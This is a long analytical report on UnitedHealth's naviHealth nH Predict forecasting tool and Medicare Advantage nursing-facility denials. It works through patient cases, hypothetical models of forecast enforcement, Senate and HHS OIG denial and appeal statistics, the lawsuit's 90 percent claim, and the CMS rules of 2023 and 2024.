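According to Huberty, his records showed that he couldn't swallow safely by himself, that his oxygen levels were unsafe and that he couldn't climb the three stairs into his home. They also contained the words "Currently not safe to return home with wife." Some of his needs, such as help with bathing, would not justify coverage on their own, but the swallowing and oxygen problems make the denial harder to defend. The successful appeal also supports Huberty's view that the denial was wrong.

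Huberty concluded that "AI directed Jim's care." The dates fit that conclusion, since the denial came in the middle of the forecast range and coverage ended just after the range did. They would also fit if a coordinator had used the forecast to schedule a review and a physician had then made an independent mistake. Huberty acknowledged that human reviewers may have made the final decision, but said that if so, they had ignored what was in Jim's records. She did not name his insurer, so the case is evidence about the use of naviHealth's tool but not about UnitedHealthcare in particular.

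KFF Health News reported a similar case from February 2023. Security Health Plan, the insurer in the 16.6-day case, moved to end coverage for Ken Drost, an 87-year-old recovering from hip surgery, after 16 days, the number naviHealth had forecast. He stayed another week at a cost of $2,624, and the insurer agreed to pay just before his third appeal hearing. Huberty was also his lawyer. Like the two earlier Wisconsin cases, this was a contested denial, so the three cases are weak evidence of how often coverage ends on the forecast date.

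### CVS's post-acute analytics program

Like UnitedHealth, CVS, which owns the large insurer Aetna, used software to reduce nursing stays. In April 2021, it introduced a program called Post-Acute Analytics, named after an outside vendor, in its Medicare Advantage plans, starting in Ohio and Kentucky. According to the Senate subcommittee, CVS described the program in its documents as real-time monitoring of patients with artificial intelligence, connected to electronic medical records, and listed medical cost savings as its main source of value.

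The program was already on a list of ideas when CVS came under pressure to cut costs. On April 21, 2021, a vice president emailed colleagues that she had been asked to find $19.5 million in Medicare savings for 2022. A colleague wrote that the company needed the changes quickly "for their bid", apparently its annual Medicare Advantage bid, due in June. Post-Acute Analytics had the largest projected savings of the ideas the group produced.

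CVS first expected to save about $4 million a year, or $10 million to $15 million over three years. By November 2021 it projected that an expanded version of the program would save $77.3 million over three years, or almost $26 million a year. Much of the increase could reflect the expansion, since CVS had approved the program in 16 states by the end of 2022. These figures are projections and don't show how much CVS saved, or whether patients needed the days it expected to cut.

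No public evidence shows that CVS set staff a target tied to each patient's forecast, or to a total of forecasts as naviHealth did. The closest thing in the subcommittee's report is CVS's plan to create a medical review team if the program succeeded, and to judge the team partly on the volume of reductions in stays at nursing facilities and inpatient rehabilitation hospitals. That target would reward cutting stays without reference to any forecast. CVS ended the program in 2023, and the report does not establish whether it ever created the team.

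## What enforcement does to a forecast: worked calculations

naviHealth reportedly expected care coordinators to keep nursing stays within 3 percent of the forecast days in 2022 and within 1 percent in 2023. Some arithmetic shows how different ways of enforcing a forecast would change patients' stays, and how they would distort any later check of the forecast's accuracy.

Suppose a model has identical data on seven hypothetical patients when they arrive at a nursing facility, but they turn out to need 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20 and 34 days of care that meets Medicare's coverage test. A model that minimizes squared error would forecast the mean, 16.6 days, for each of them, which is the same as the forecast in Frances Walter's case.

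One percent of 16.6 days is about four hours, and 3 percent is about twelve. Coverage runs in whole days, so a coordinator couldn't sensibly apply the 1 percent target to one patient. Only the patient who needs 17 days comes within 3 percent of the forecast, and no patient comes within 1 percent. The average squared error is 65.1, so the typical error is about 8 days, or roughly half the forecast.

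### Model one: a pull towards the forecast

In the first model, staff move every stay part of the way from what the patient needs to what the forecast predicts:

actual stay = (1 − *k*) × needed stay + *k* × forecast

The number *k* is the strength of enforcement. At 0 the forecast has no effect, and at 1 everyone leaves on the forecast day.

| Days needed | Stay when *k* = 0.5 | Stay when *k* = 0.9 |
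|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.3 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| 12 | 14.3 | 16.1 |
| 15 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 17 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 16.9 |
| 34 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| **Mean: 16.6** | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| **Average squared error: 65.1** | 16.3 | 0.65 |

The mean doesn't change, because the forecast equals the mean need. Each patient's distance from the forecast is multiplied by (1 − *k*), so the squared error is multiplied by (1 − *k*)². At *k* = 0.9 this factor is 0.01, so the squared error falls by 99 percent.

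The model is no better at predicting recovery. It still doesn't distinguish the patient who needs 8 days from the one who needs 34, and the second patient now leaves more than two weeks early. But someone who compared only forecasts and actual stays would find a typical error of less than a day.

In this case, accuracy after deployment measures compliance. If we knew that the squared error was 65.1 before enforcement and 16.3 afterwards, we could work out that *k* was 0.5. Without the earlier figure, we couldn't distinguish a poor forecast that staff enforced from an excellent one that they ignored. If naviHealth published a comparison of forecasts and stays from 2023, readers would face the same problem.

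Other common checks don't solve this problem. One forecast for all seven patients, like the calibrated forecast in Perdomo's example, is right on average but explains none of the variation between them. A real model gives different forecasts to different groups, and pulling each group's stays towards its own forecast would raise the share of variation that the forecasts appear to explain.

Checking calibration revealed the harmful model in van Amsterdam and colleagues' cancer example, but it doesn't reveal the effect of enforcement here. The average stay matches the forecast before and after enforcement because some patients lose as many days in total as others gain. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that stays calibrated has no average effect within a group, but it can still have effects on individuals that cancel out.

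Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on monitoring medical software seems to concentrate on predictive performance. Ross and Herman reported that the FDA doesn't evaluate insurers' coverage tools the way it evaluates tools that doctors use. If a regulator did monitor the predictive performance of insurers' tools, an insurer could improve its score by enforcing its forecasts more strictly.

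Enforcement can also hide the error in a forecast that is wrong on average. Suppose the model initially forecasts 12 days, 4.6 days below the mean need. At *k* = 0.9, the average stay is 12.5 days, so the forecast looks only half a day too short.

Retraining would correct this, but slowly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that combine a part the model can't influence with a part that follows its prediction. Its result implies that the forecast in Model one approaches the mean need, and that the remaining gap is multiplied by *k* at each retraining. At *k* = 0.9, it takes seven retrainings to halve the gap.

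Hardt also shows that three successive versions of a model are enough to calculate how strongly it affects outcomes. The forecasts here would be 12, 12.46 and 12.87 days. The second increase is about 0.9 times the first. This ratio gives *k*, which a developer could use to calculate the mean need of 16.6 days. But the method requires enforcement to stay constant. If managers tightened it between versions, as former naviHealth employees describe, the ratio would no longer give *k*.

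### Model two: a cap at the forecast

In the second model, patients who need to stay past the forecast day lose coverage that day and leave. Everyone else leaves when they no longer need the facility. The developer then retrains the forecasting model on the resulting stays.

With a cap of 16.6 days, the patients who need 17, 20 and 34 days all leave after 16.6 days. The average stay falls to 13.5 days, which becomes the new forecast and cap. The new cap also shortens the stay of the patient who needs 15 days, so the average falls again.

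| Version of the model | Forecast and cap | Average stay | Average squared error | Needed days lost, out of 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.6 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Second | 13.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 32 |
| Third | 12.0 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 38 |
| Fourth | 11.2 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 42 |
| Fifth | 10.5 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 45 |
| Limit after many retrainings | 8 | 8 | 0 | 60 |

The forecast tends towards 8 days, the fewest that any patient in the group needs. By then, patients would be losing more than half the days they need, even though the measured error would have fallen at every step.

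Any forecast of 8 days or less, even one day, has no error, because all seven patients leave on the forecast day. The performative optimum, which is the forecast with the lowest error after accounting for its own effect on when patients leave, is therefore useless as a guide to how much care they need. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) observes that success in performative prediction amounts to "ensuring that the population is highly predictable", which an insurer could achieve by sending everyone home on the first day.

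Every forecast of 8 days or less is also performatively stable, since retraining on the stays it produces gives the same forecast. The guarantee of a single stable model doesn't apply because stays respond too strongly to short forecasts. A cap of 16.6 days determines when three of the seven patients leave, and a cap of 8 days or less does so for all seven.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for reaching stability with far fewer releases of a model. That would save a developer time, but in Model two the forecast would still fall to about 8 days or less, only sooner.

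Airlines can fall into a similar spiral. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) examines an airline that uses past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to hold for high-fare passengers, but ignores how offering cheap tickets reduces those sales. The airline therefore underestimates high-fare demand, holds fewer seats for it and sells more cheap tickets, which lowers high-fare sales again.

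The airline loses revenue, so it has a reason to find the mistake. An insurer in Model two would save money on nursing stays as its forecasts fell, at least until more patients returned to hospital, and its accuracy figures would also improve.

If the developer never retrains the model, the forecast stays at 16.6 days instead of falling further, but the patient who needs 34 days still loses 17.4 of them. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, warned Ross and Herman about this danger of relying on an average: "The people who are the neediest are going to suffer." Meanwhile, the insurer could truthfully call its forecasts generous, because patients were leaving an average of three days sooner than forecast.

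If the developer knew which stays the first cap had ended, correcting for censored stays would recover the median need of 15 days, because four of the seven patients leave when they are ready. It wouldn't recover the mean, because the records don't show whether the last three patients needed 17 days or 70. After one retraining, the correction couldn't recover the median either.

Whether anything like this spiral could affect nH Predict depends on its training data. A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the database includes information about the care of other Medicare Advantage members. Insurers may have ended some of those members' stays, but we don't know how many.

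Former case managers described a woman paralyzed on one side by a stroke who received a forecast of 20 days. Ross and Herman put the average for severely impaired stroke patients at almost double that. A forecast this low could result from training on shortened stays, a database with different patients, or something in her records that pointed to a faster recovery.

### Model three: a target for the total

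The third model is closest to the target Ross and Herman described, which applied to patients' combined days. The seven patients' forecasts total 116 days, so a 1 percent target allows about 117.

The patient who needs 34 days uses 17.4 more than her forecast, so the other six together have to use about 17 fewer than theirs to offset the extra days. In this group they can do that and still get all the care they need, because they need 82 days in total and their combined forecast is 99.4. When forecasts are right on average and the patients are typical, staff can meet the target without cutting anyone's care.

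But a coordinator may not get typical patients. Suppose a second person who needs 34 days replaces the one who needs 8. The group now needs 142 days, and the coordinator has to cut 25. The target doesn't determine who loses them. The coordinator could take about three and a half days from everyone, or end one of the long stays at day 9. In both cases the average stay would match the forecast almost exactly.

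Chance alone would often put a coordinator over the limit. One coordinator in STAT's reporting had 27 patients at a time. If they were all like the original seven and a new patient replaced each one who left, the coordinator would handle about 50 a month. The average stay of 50 such patients would typically vary by about 7 percent by chance. Even if the forecasts were exactly right on average, a coordinator who never shortened a stay would miss the 1 percent target in about 43 percent of months.

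Over a full year, with about 600 patients, a coordinator would have about a 30 percent chance of missing the 1 percent target, compared with about 7 percent for a 3 percent target. So the reported change from 3 percent to 1 percent could have caused many more coordinators to miss their target through no fault of their own.

naviHealth said it based the 1 percent target on company-wide data, which would make it much more reasonable. Among 100,000 patients like these, chance variation would be only about 0.15 percent, so a gap of 1 percent would be a sign that the forecasts, the patients or the care had changed. Applied to one person's monthly results, the same number mostly measures luck.

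Meeting a target for the total also keeps a forecast that is too low from being corrected. If the average forecast is 14 days and staff keep the average stay at 14, retraining produces an average forecast of 14 again. If staff were allowed to exceed the target by 1 percent and did so each time, the average forecast would rise by 1 percent at each retraining and take 17 retrainings to get from 14 days back to 16.6. With a 3 percent tolerance, it would take six.

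### What breaks each model

In model one, staff lengthen short stays as well as shorten long ones. A facility might keep a patient an extra day or two because it had planned around the forecast date. But an insurer seems unlikely to pay for almost 16 days when the patient needs 8. The 99 percent fall in squared error is therefore an extreme case.

A more realistic version would leave short stays unchanged and shorten only the long ones towards the forecast. It also roughly represents physicians who sometimes allow extra days. At *k* = 0.9, the average stay would fall to 13.8 days. With repeated retraining, the forecast would settle at about 11.1 days, well below the mean need but above the 8 days that a strict cap produces.

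Appeals can do even more to stop the spiral in Model two. If the one patient in seven who needs 34 days wins every appeal and stays for all of them, while the cap still applies to everyone else, the forecast settles at 15.8 days because her long stay remains in the data. This would prevent most of the fall. Ross and Herman report that a naviHealth supervisor presented figures to staff indicating that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of 2023.

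Families who pay for extra days have the same effect, but only if the database records when the patient left the facility. If it records when coverage ended, the data omits the days the family paid for and the forecast falls as before. Recording the full stay can also make the forecast too high. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care. Medicare wouldn't have covered a whole year in a facility, so training on the full length of such a stay would overstate what an insurer should pay for.

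Letting each patient stay slightly beyond the forecast would also weaken the cap. If staff allowed up to 3 percent more time, the forecast would stop falling at about 9.7 days, and with 1 percent it would stop at about 8.5 days.

None of the three models holds if physicians decide each case on its merits, as UnitedHealth Group says its medical directors do. If the forecast also has no other effect on stays, *k* is 0 and there is no cap. If physicians defer to the forecast, as former employees described, enforcement is stronger.

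No public record shows which of these models, if any, fits nH Predict. The written goals resemble Model three, but former coordinators' accounts of pressure to meet the forecast date sound more like the first two.

Ross and Herman reported that the coordinators' results for the summer of 2023 were above the 1 percent line, which is evidence that not every stay was strictly capped at its forecast. Under a strict cap, combined stays could never exceed the combined forecast, and in the seven-patient example they would be 18 percent below it.

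## What denial and appeal figures show, 2019 to 2026

The dates on which insurers stopped paying would be the best evidence of whether staff ended coverage on the forecast date, but most of those dates are not public. Congress and federal investigators have instead published figures on how often insurers refuse to approve a patient's initial admission to a facility, and how often they reverse those refusals on appeal. Much of the public case against naviHealth relies on these figures.

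### UnitedHealthcare's denials from 2019 to 2022

In 2023 the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS how often they denied prior authorization for each type of facility. Insurers don't have to report this breakdown to Medicare. The subcommittee's majority staff published the results in October 2024. The table gives the percentage of admission requests that each company denied before any appeal.

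| Year | UnitedHealthcare, nursing facilities | UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospitals | UnitedHealthcare, long-term care hospitals | UnitedHealthcare, all three | Humana, nursing facilities | CVS, nursing facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4 | 43.6 | 53.7 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 18.8 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 41.8 | 50.9 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 19.0 |
| 2021 | 7.3 | 55.4 | 69.2 | 16.3 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| 2022 | 12.6 | 71.4 | 83.7 | 22.7 | 6.3 | 19.7 |

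UnitedHealthcare's rate for all three types together rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent, a relative increase of 161 percent. The subcommittee reported an increase of 172 percent. Rounding can't explain the difference, and the request counts in the subcommittee's appendix give an increase of about 164 percent.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold from 2019 to 2022, as the number of denials grew from about 3,000 to about 34,000. Over the same period, its denial rate for all care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Post-acute care makes up a small part of all requests, so anyone watching the overall rate would have missed the change.

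UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose from an unusually low level. Even in 2022 it denied a smaller share of nursing facility requests than CVS did in any of the four years. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017 and never denied more than 7.1 percent in this period, so hiring naviHealth doesn't by itself produce a high denial rate.

Denials also rose at rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, where UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth did not use nH Predict. Judging by the request counts, these hospitals account for about 40 percent of UnitedHealthcare's additional denials. If the company is right, something else raised denials there, and it could have raised them at nursing facilities too.

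A different piece of software could explain the figures. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. Minutes that the subcommittee obtained record "an increase in adverse determination rate" during testing, and attribute it to evidence against approval that the original reviews had missed. naviHealth's reviewers could also explain the figures, since they handled requests for all three types of facility, and so could a stricter company policy.

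UnitedHealthcare objected that the Senate report "mischaracterizes the Medicare Advantage program and our clinical practices", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. It also said the report ignored Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of post-acute care. Those criteria could explain why insurers deny post-acute care more often than other care. But they explain the rise poorly, because they had not changed substantially since 2019, except for some that Medicare relaxed during the pandemic.

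UnitedHealthcare had a better answer on home health care. The subcommittee noted that the insurer's home health requests more than quadrupled in naviHealth's first full year, and suspected that it was sending people home instead of to a facility. UnitedHealthcare replied that it had begun requiring prior authorization for some home health services that previously didn't need it, which would increase requests even if no more patients went home.

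### Two dates for naviHealth's start

Linking the rise to naviHealth also depends on when naviHealth took over the work, and the accounts differ. UnitedHealth Group gives July 1, 2019, ten months before Optum bought naviHealth. The subcommittee counts 2022 as naviHealth's first full year, and it found a March 2021 agenda announcing that UnitedHealthcare's Medicare division would be "moving" post-acute care to naviHealth.

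Both dates could be right if the work moved in stages. The company says in its filing that naviHealth began providing "certain" services in 2019, so a larger transfer could have followed in 2021, but neither document describes a staged move.

If naviHealth's work is counted from the earlier date, it was already involved for half of 2019, when UnitedHealthcare denied only 1.4 percent of nursing facility requests. If it is counted from the later date, the denial rate had nearly tripled before the main transfer began. The largest yearly increase, 5.3 percentage points, came in 2022. The rise therefore began before the 2021 transfer and sped up after it. This is consistent with naviHealth contributing to the rise, but its arrival cannot fully explain it.

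According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the judge allowed the plaintiffs to obtain documents from before July 2019, which could serve as circumstantial evidence. One reason the judge cited was the Senate finding that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The judge did not rule that the tool caused the increase.

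### Nineteen insurers in June 2024

A 2026 study by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers. Together they insure 29.3 million people, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

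The insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, and individual companies' denial rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

naviHealth processed half of all the requests. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent where insurers did the work themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These are raw rates, so some of the gap may reflect the patients or the insurers that hire naviHealth. For-profit plans denied 13 percent of requests and nonprofit plans 8 percent, as LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports, and naviHealth's clients include the large for-profit insurers UnitedHealthcare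 and Humana.

The widest gap was between people who already lived in a nursing home, for whom insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests, and everyone else, for whom they denied 11 percent. Reviewers may have assumed that the custodial care these residents received was enough, but a resident who breaks a hip can need daily skilled therapy as much as anyone.

A companion study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers reversed 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. For rehabilitation hospitals, they reversed 43 percent, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. naviHealth denied 73 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68 percent for rehabilitation hospitals. Insurers denied requests for these hospitals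 far more often than requests for nursing facilities, but reversed a smaller share of the denials that were appealed.

In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about the new findings. They argued that the problems in the 2024 report "either endure or have grown worse". For UnitedHealthcare, "endure" is closer to the truth, because its denial rate for nursing facilities rose slightly, from 12.6 percent in 2022 to 12.9 percent in June 2024. The senators equate this increase with thousands of extra denials a year, but at the 2022 volume of requests it comes to about 800. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates fell to 66 percent for rehabilitation hospitals and 71 percent for long-term care hospitals.

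The argument is stronger for Humana, whose denial rate for nursing facilities rose from 6.3 to 13.5 percent. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, includes the senators' letter to Humana. The letter appears to misstate Humana's denial rate for rehabilitation hospitals as 72 percent. Press accounts of the study give 72 percent as the rate for long-term care hospitals and 54 percent as the rate for rehabilitation hospitals.

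Snowbeck (2026) reports in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* that UnitedHealth Group did not comment when the studies came out. The Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, pointed out in Fierce Healthcare's *OIG* that the data predate insurers' commitments to require prior authorization for fewer services. In May 2026, for example, UnitedHealthcare said it was dropping the requirement for 30 percent of the services that had needed it. These commitments do not show whether patients who still need approval for a nursing facility now fare any better.

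### Refused admissions and ended stays

A forecast of how long a patient will stay most directly affects when coverage ends, which admission figures don't measure. An insurer could approve every admission and still end coverage too early for every patient.

UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023, 13 months before June 2024, the month that HHS OIG studied. If so, coordinators' use of the forecast can't directly explain naviHealth's 14 percent denial rate that month. If the forecast had been a major cause of UnitedHealthcare's denials in 2022, we would also expect the rate to fall once coordinators stopped using it, but it stayed about the same. Other changes could have hidden a fall, or reviewers could have kept habits they formed while using the tool, but this is modest evidence that nH Predict was not the main reason for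 refused admissions.

Comparable figures on ended coverage do not appear to be public. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations letter asks UnitedHealthcare for them, for each year since 2023:

- how many members in nursing facilities received a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage
- how long they had stayed, on average, before the notice
- how many appealed, and what share won
- how many winners then received another notice, and how soon

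The last item would help test the former coordinator's account that new reviews started as soon as a patient won an appeal. The senators asked for answers by July 28, 2026. No reply appears to have been published.

These numbers would need careful reading because many notices involve no dispute. Facilities give the notice when covered services are ending, even if everyone agrees that the patient is ready to leave. The senators also didn't ask what nH Predict had forecast for each patient, so an average stay of 17 days before the notice could mean that reviewers followed 17-day forecasts, or that patients were typically ready to leave at about that time.

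The letter repeats a question from the previous autumn, when Blumenthal (2025) asked whether UnitedHealthcare still barred AI from making final denials. He complained that the public had "little more than insurers' promises" to rely on. CMS had proposed more detailed reporting in December 2024 but left it out of the final rule in April 2025. HHS OIG has since recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. This would supply the missing data on admissions but not on ended stays.

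The lawsuit may produce some of the missing figures. UnitedHealth Group agreed to give the plaintiffs data on the number of notices it issued, and offered records from a random sample of the members they want to represent. The sample could be more informative than a national total, because each record could include the forecast, the date of the review and the date coverage ended.

Public claims about the timing of denials currently have little evidence behind them. In their complaint, the Estate of Gene B. Lokken and other patients allege that members "rarely stay in a nursing home more than 14 days" before denials begin, citing STAT but giving no count. Coverage lasted a similar time, roughly 16 to 18 days, in the four Wisconsin cases described earlier, but all four were contested denials.

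### The 90 percent claim

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate and that UnitedHealth knows it. This is the best-known number in the dispute, but it is an alleged overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed, and doesn't measure the forecast's accuracy. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken puts the overturn rate at more than 90 percent, counting both the company's own appeals process and hearings before federal administrative judges. The allegation begins "Upon information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe it to be true but don't know it at first hand.

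An overturn rate of 90 percent is believable. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of appealed nursing facility denials in June 2024. But in those cases the insurer was reconsidering its own refusal to approve an admission. A fast appeal against the end of coverage goes to an outside reviewer, who may agree with the patient more or less often.

The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but it cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed just under 10 percent of all denials in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and HHS OIG found a rate of 18 percent for nursing facilities. These rates are much higher than the complaint's figure, but they still support the plaintiffs' broader point that most patients don't appeal.

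The complaint's 90 percent overturn rate also applies only to the few denials that patients appealed. If they appealed only 2 in every 1,000, that rate would reveal fewer than two errors and leave the other 998 denials unexamined.

### How many denials were wrong

By a rough calculation from the 2026 figures, patients appealed 18 of every 100 denials of nursing facility admission. Insurers reversed about 17 of those denials and upheld about one.

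Suppose that every reversal marks a wrong denial and that every denial upheld on appeal was right. If *q* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then

share of all denials that were wrong = 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × *q*

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% |
| All | 99% |

The data are compatible with a share of wrong denials anywhere from 17 to 99 percent. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials at the same 18 percent rate, the range for naviHealth would be almost identical. For the share to reach 90 percent, about 89 percent of the unappealed denials would have to be wrong.

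The overturn rate of 95 percent may not hold for all denials, because patients don't choose at random which ones to appeal. A hospital is more likely to help with an appeal when its doctors think the insurer has made an obvious mistake. If 30 of 100 denials were wrong, and people appealed 17 of those 30 but only one of the 70 correct ones, the overturn rate would be about 94 percent even though most of the denials were right.

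Patients who are confused or have no family nearby may accept denials they would easily have overturned on appeal. Appealed denials were probably still wrong more often than the rest, but these figures can't show by how much.

Reversals are also an imperfect measure of mistakes. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, AHIP, the insurers' trade group, responded that some denials have administrative causes such as missing documents, and that insurers often reverse a denial after the provider's office supplies them. Suppose a hospital forgets to attach a therapist's notes, and the insurer denies the request, then approves the stay after receiving the notes. The patient qualified all along and had to wait, but the reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on incomplete records. If most reversals were like this one, and we count only errors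 of judgment, the lower bound could fall well below 17 percent.

Missing documents are a less convincing explanation for naviHealth's 97 percent. In January 2023, a naviHealth employee told colleagues that the company's online checklist made staff much less likely to have to go back to providers for more information, according to an email the subcommittee obtained. Incomplete requests should then have been less of a problem at naviHealth than elsewhere, yet it denied more requests than other contractors did, and insurers reversed nearly all of the denials that patients appealed.

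UnitedHealthcare's reversal rate of nearly 100% could also mean that it gives way to almost anyone who appeals. In that case, a reversal would be weak evidence that the first decision was wrong. A denial that survives an appeal isn't necessarily right either. Jim's family lost their first appeal and won their second, though their dispute was over the end of coverage.

An insurer could lower its overturn rate without making fewer mistakes overall. The same email acknowledged "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for post-acute care, and UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases patients were likely to appeal. They described the goal as making the correct decision early. But if the company took extra care only with those cases, its overturn rate could fall while patients who were unlikely to appeal gained nothing.

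Auditing a sample of all denials avoids the bias that comes from looking only at those that patients or providers appealed. HHS OIG audited a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 and found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the unappealed nursing facility denials in 2024 were wrong at that rate, about 28 percent of all nursing facility denials would have been wrong. The true share could well be higher, because the audit covered every kind of care and identified post-acute facilities as one of the most likely areas for wrongful denials.

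## Rules and lawsuits, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 CMS tightened the rules on how Medicare Advantage plans decide what to cover, citing the federal audit of 2019 denials as one of its reasons. In November 2023 patients sued UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, and another group soon sued Humana. The new rules mostly govern the final decision to deny coverage, and the surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on who made that decision. But a forecast can shorten a stay well before anyone decides to deny coverage.

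### What a plan may base a denial on

The April 2023 rule applies to coverage from January 2024. Plans must use traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, including those for nursing facility care, and may not deny care for a reason outside those criteria. CMS gave the example of a hospital patient whose doctor orders a stay in a nursing facility. If the patient meets the criteria, the plan can't refuse the stay and redirect them to home health care.

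Reviewers must also consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In the explanation it published with the rule, CMS told plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and not to rely on software that doesn't account for them.

A plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. It has to publish them and base them on widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature. Medicare's test for a nursing stay is broad enough that a plan could argue it needs extra criteria to apply the test consistently, but an unpublished forecast of 17 days could not qualify as one.

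In May 2023, a month after CMS issued the rule, naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization. The timing suggests that the change was a response to the rule but doesn't prove it.

CMS addressed software more directly in a memo to plans on February 6, 2024. A plan may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but it remains responsible for following the rules. An algorithm that decided coverage from a large data set instead of the patient's own history and notes would violate those rules. Software can help predict how long a patient's nursing stay will last, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending coverage. The plan must reassess the patient before it sends a notice, and may stop paying only if the patient no longer meets the level-of-care test.

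The woman with the broken hip has a 17-day forecast. On day 15, her plan can send a notice if her records show that she no longer needs daily skilled therapy, but not just because day 17 is close.

The memo also bars plans from using AI to shift their coverage criteria over time. This would rule out the cap example, where each retraining tightened the limit on stays. An insurer that used a forecast retrained this way as a coverage criterion would be tightening its policy without anyone rewriting it. If the insurer used the same forecast only to schedule reviews, the ban would not clearly apply.

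CMS's word "alone" leaves open how much weight a forecast may have alongside the patient's records. A physician who reads a woman's notes, sees the forecast and concludes that she is ready to leave hasn't relied on the prediction alone, even if they would have kept her in the facility without it. An auditor would struggle to tell whether the forecast changed the decision, because the denial would cite her condition either way.

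The rule has had no obvious effect on refused admissions. In June 2024, five months after the rule took effect, UnitedHealthcare denied about the same share of nursing facility requests as in 2022, and Humana's share had doubled. Both insurers might have denied more without the rule. The memo's example concerns ended stays, for which there are no public figures to compare.

### Review dates and staff targets

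Former naviHealth employees and internal documents suggest that forecasts could influence stays through review timing, physicians' judgment, discharge plans and staff targets. The federal rules address some of these much better than others.

The CMS rules require a plan to reassess the patient before ending coverage, but they don't specify when. A coordinator who schedules a review for day 15 because an algorithm predicted a 17-day stay has complied, as long as the review is genuine. The plan can also review the case again a few days after the patient wins an appeal.

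The April 2023 rule requires an approval for a course of treatment to last as long as the treatment is medically necessary, so a patient could argue that a plan shouldn't approve a nursing stay a few days at a time. But the rule doesn't appear to have ended that practice. In its 2026 account of continued-stay review, UnitedHealth Group still describes coordinators authorizing more days at each review.

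The rules address physicians' judgment better. A physician who ended coverage based only on the 16.6-day forecast would now clearly break them. In Frances Walter's case, though, the naviHealth medical director cited the forecast and also asserted that she had recovered enough to leave. Judges and regulators could fault that decision for misreading her condition, as the judge did in 2020, but it is less clear whether they could fault it for citing the forecast.

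CMS expressly allows predictions to be used in discharge planning. If everyone plans for discharge on day 17 and the patient leaves that day without a denial, the insurer has made no adverse decision for a regulator to examine.

The largest gap is that neither the 2023 rule nor the memo covers performance goals for care coordinators. An older Medicare regulation prohibits plans from paying physicians to limit medically necessary care for a particular member, but naviHealth's reported target applied to coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, and to patients' combined days. If a coordinator worried about the target refers a doubtful case to a physician, who decides it on the patient's records, the plan has followed the memo, even though the case might never have reached the physician without the target. The targets STAT reported date from 2022 and 2023, before the rule took effect,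 and it isn't publicly known whether the company kept them.

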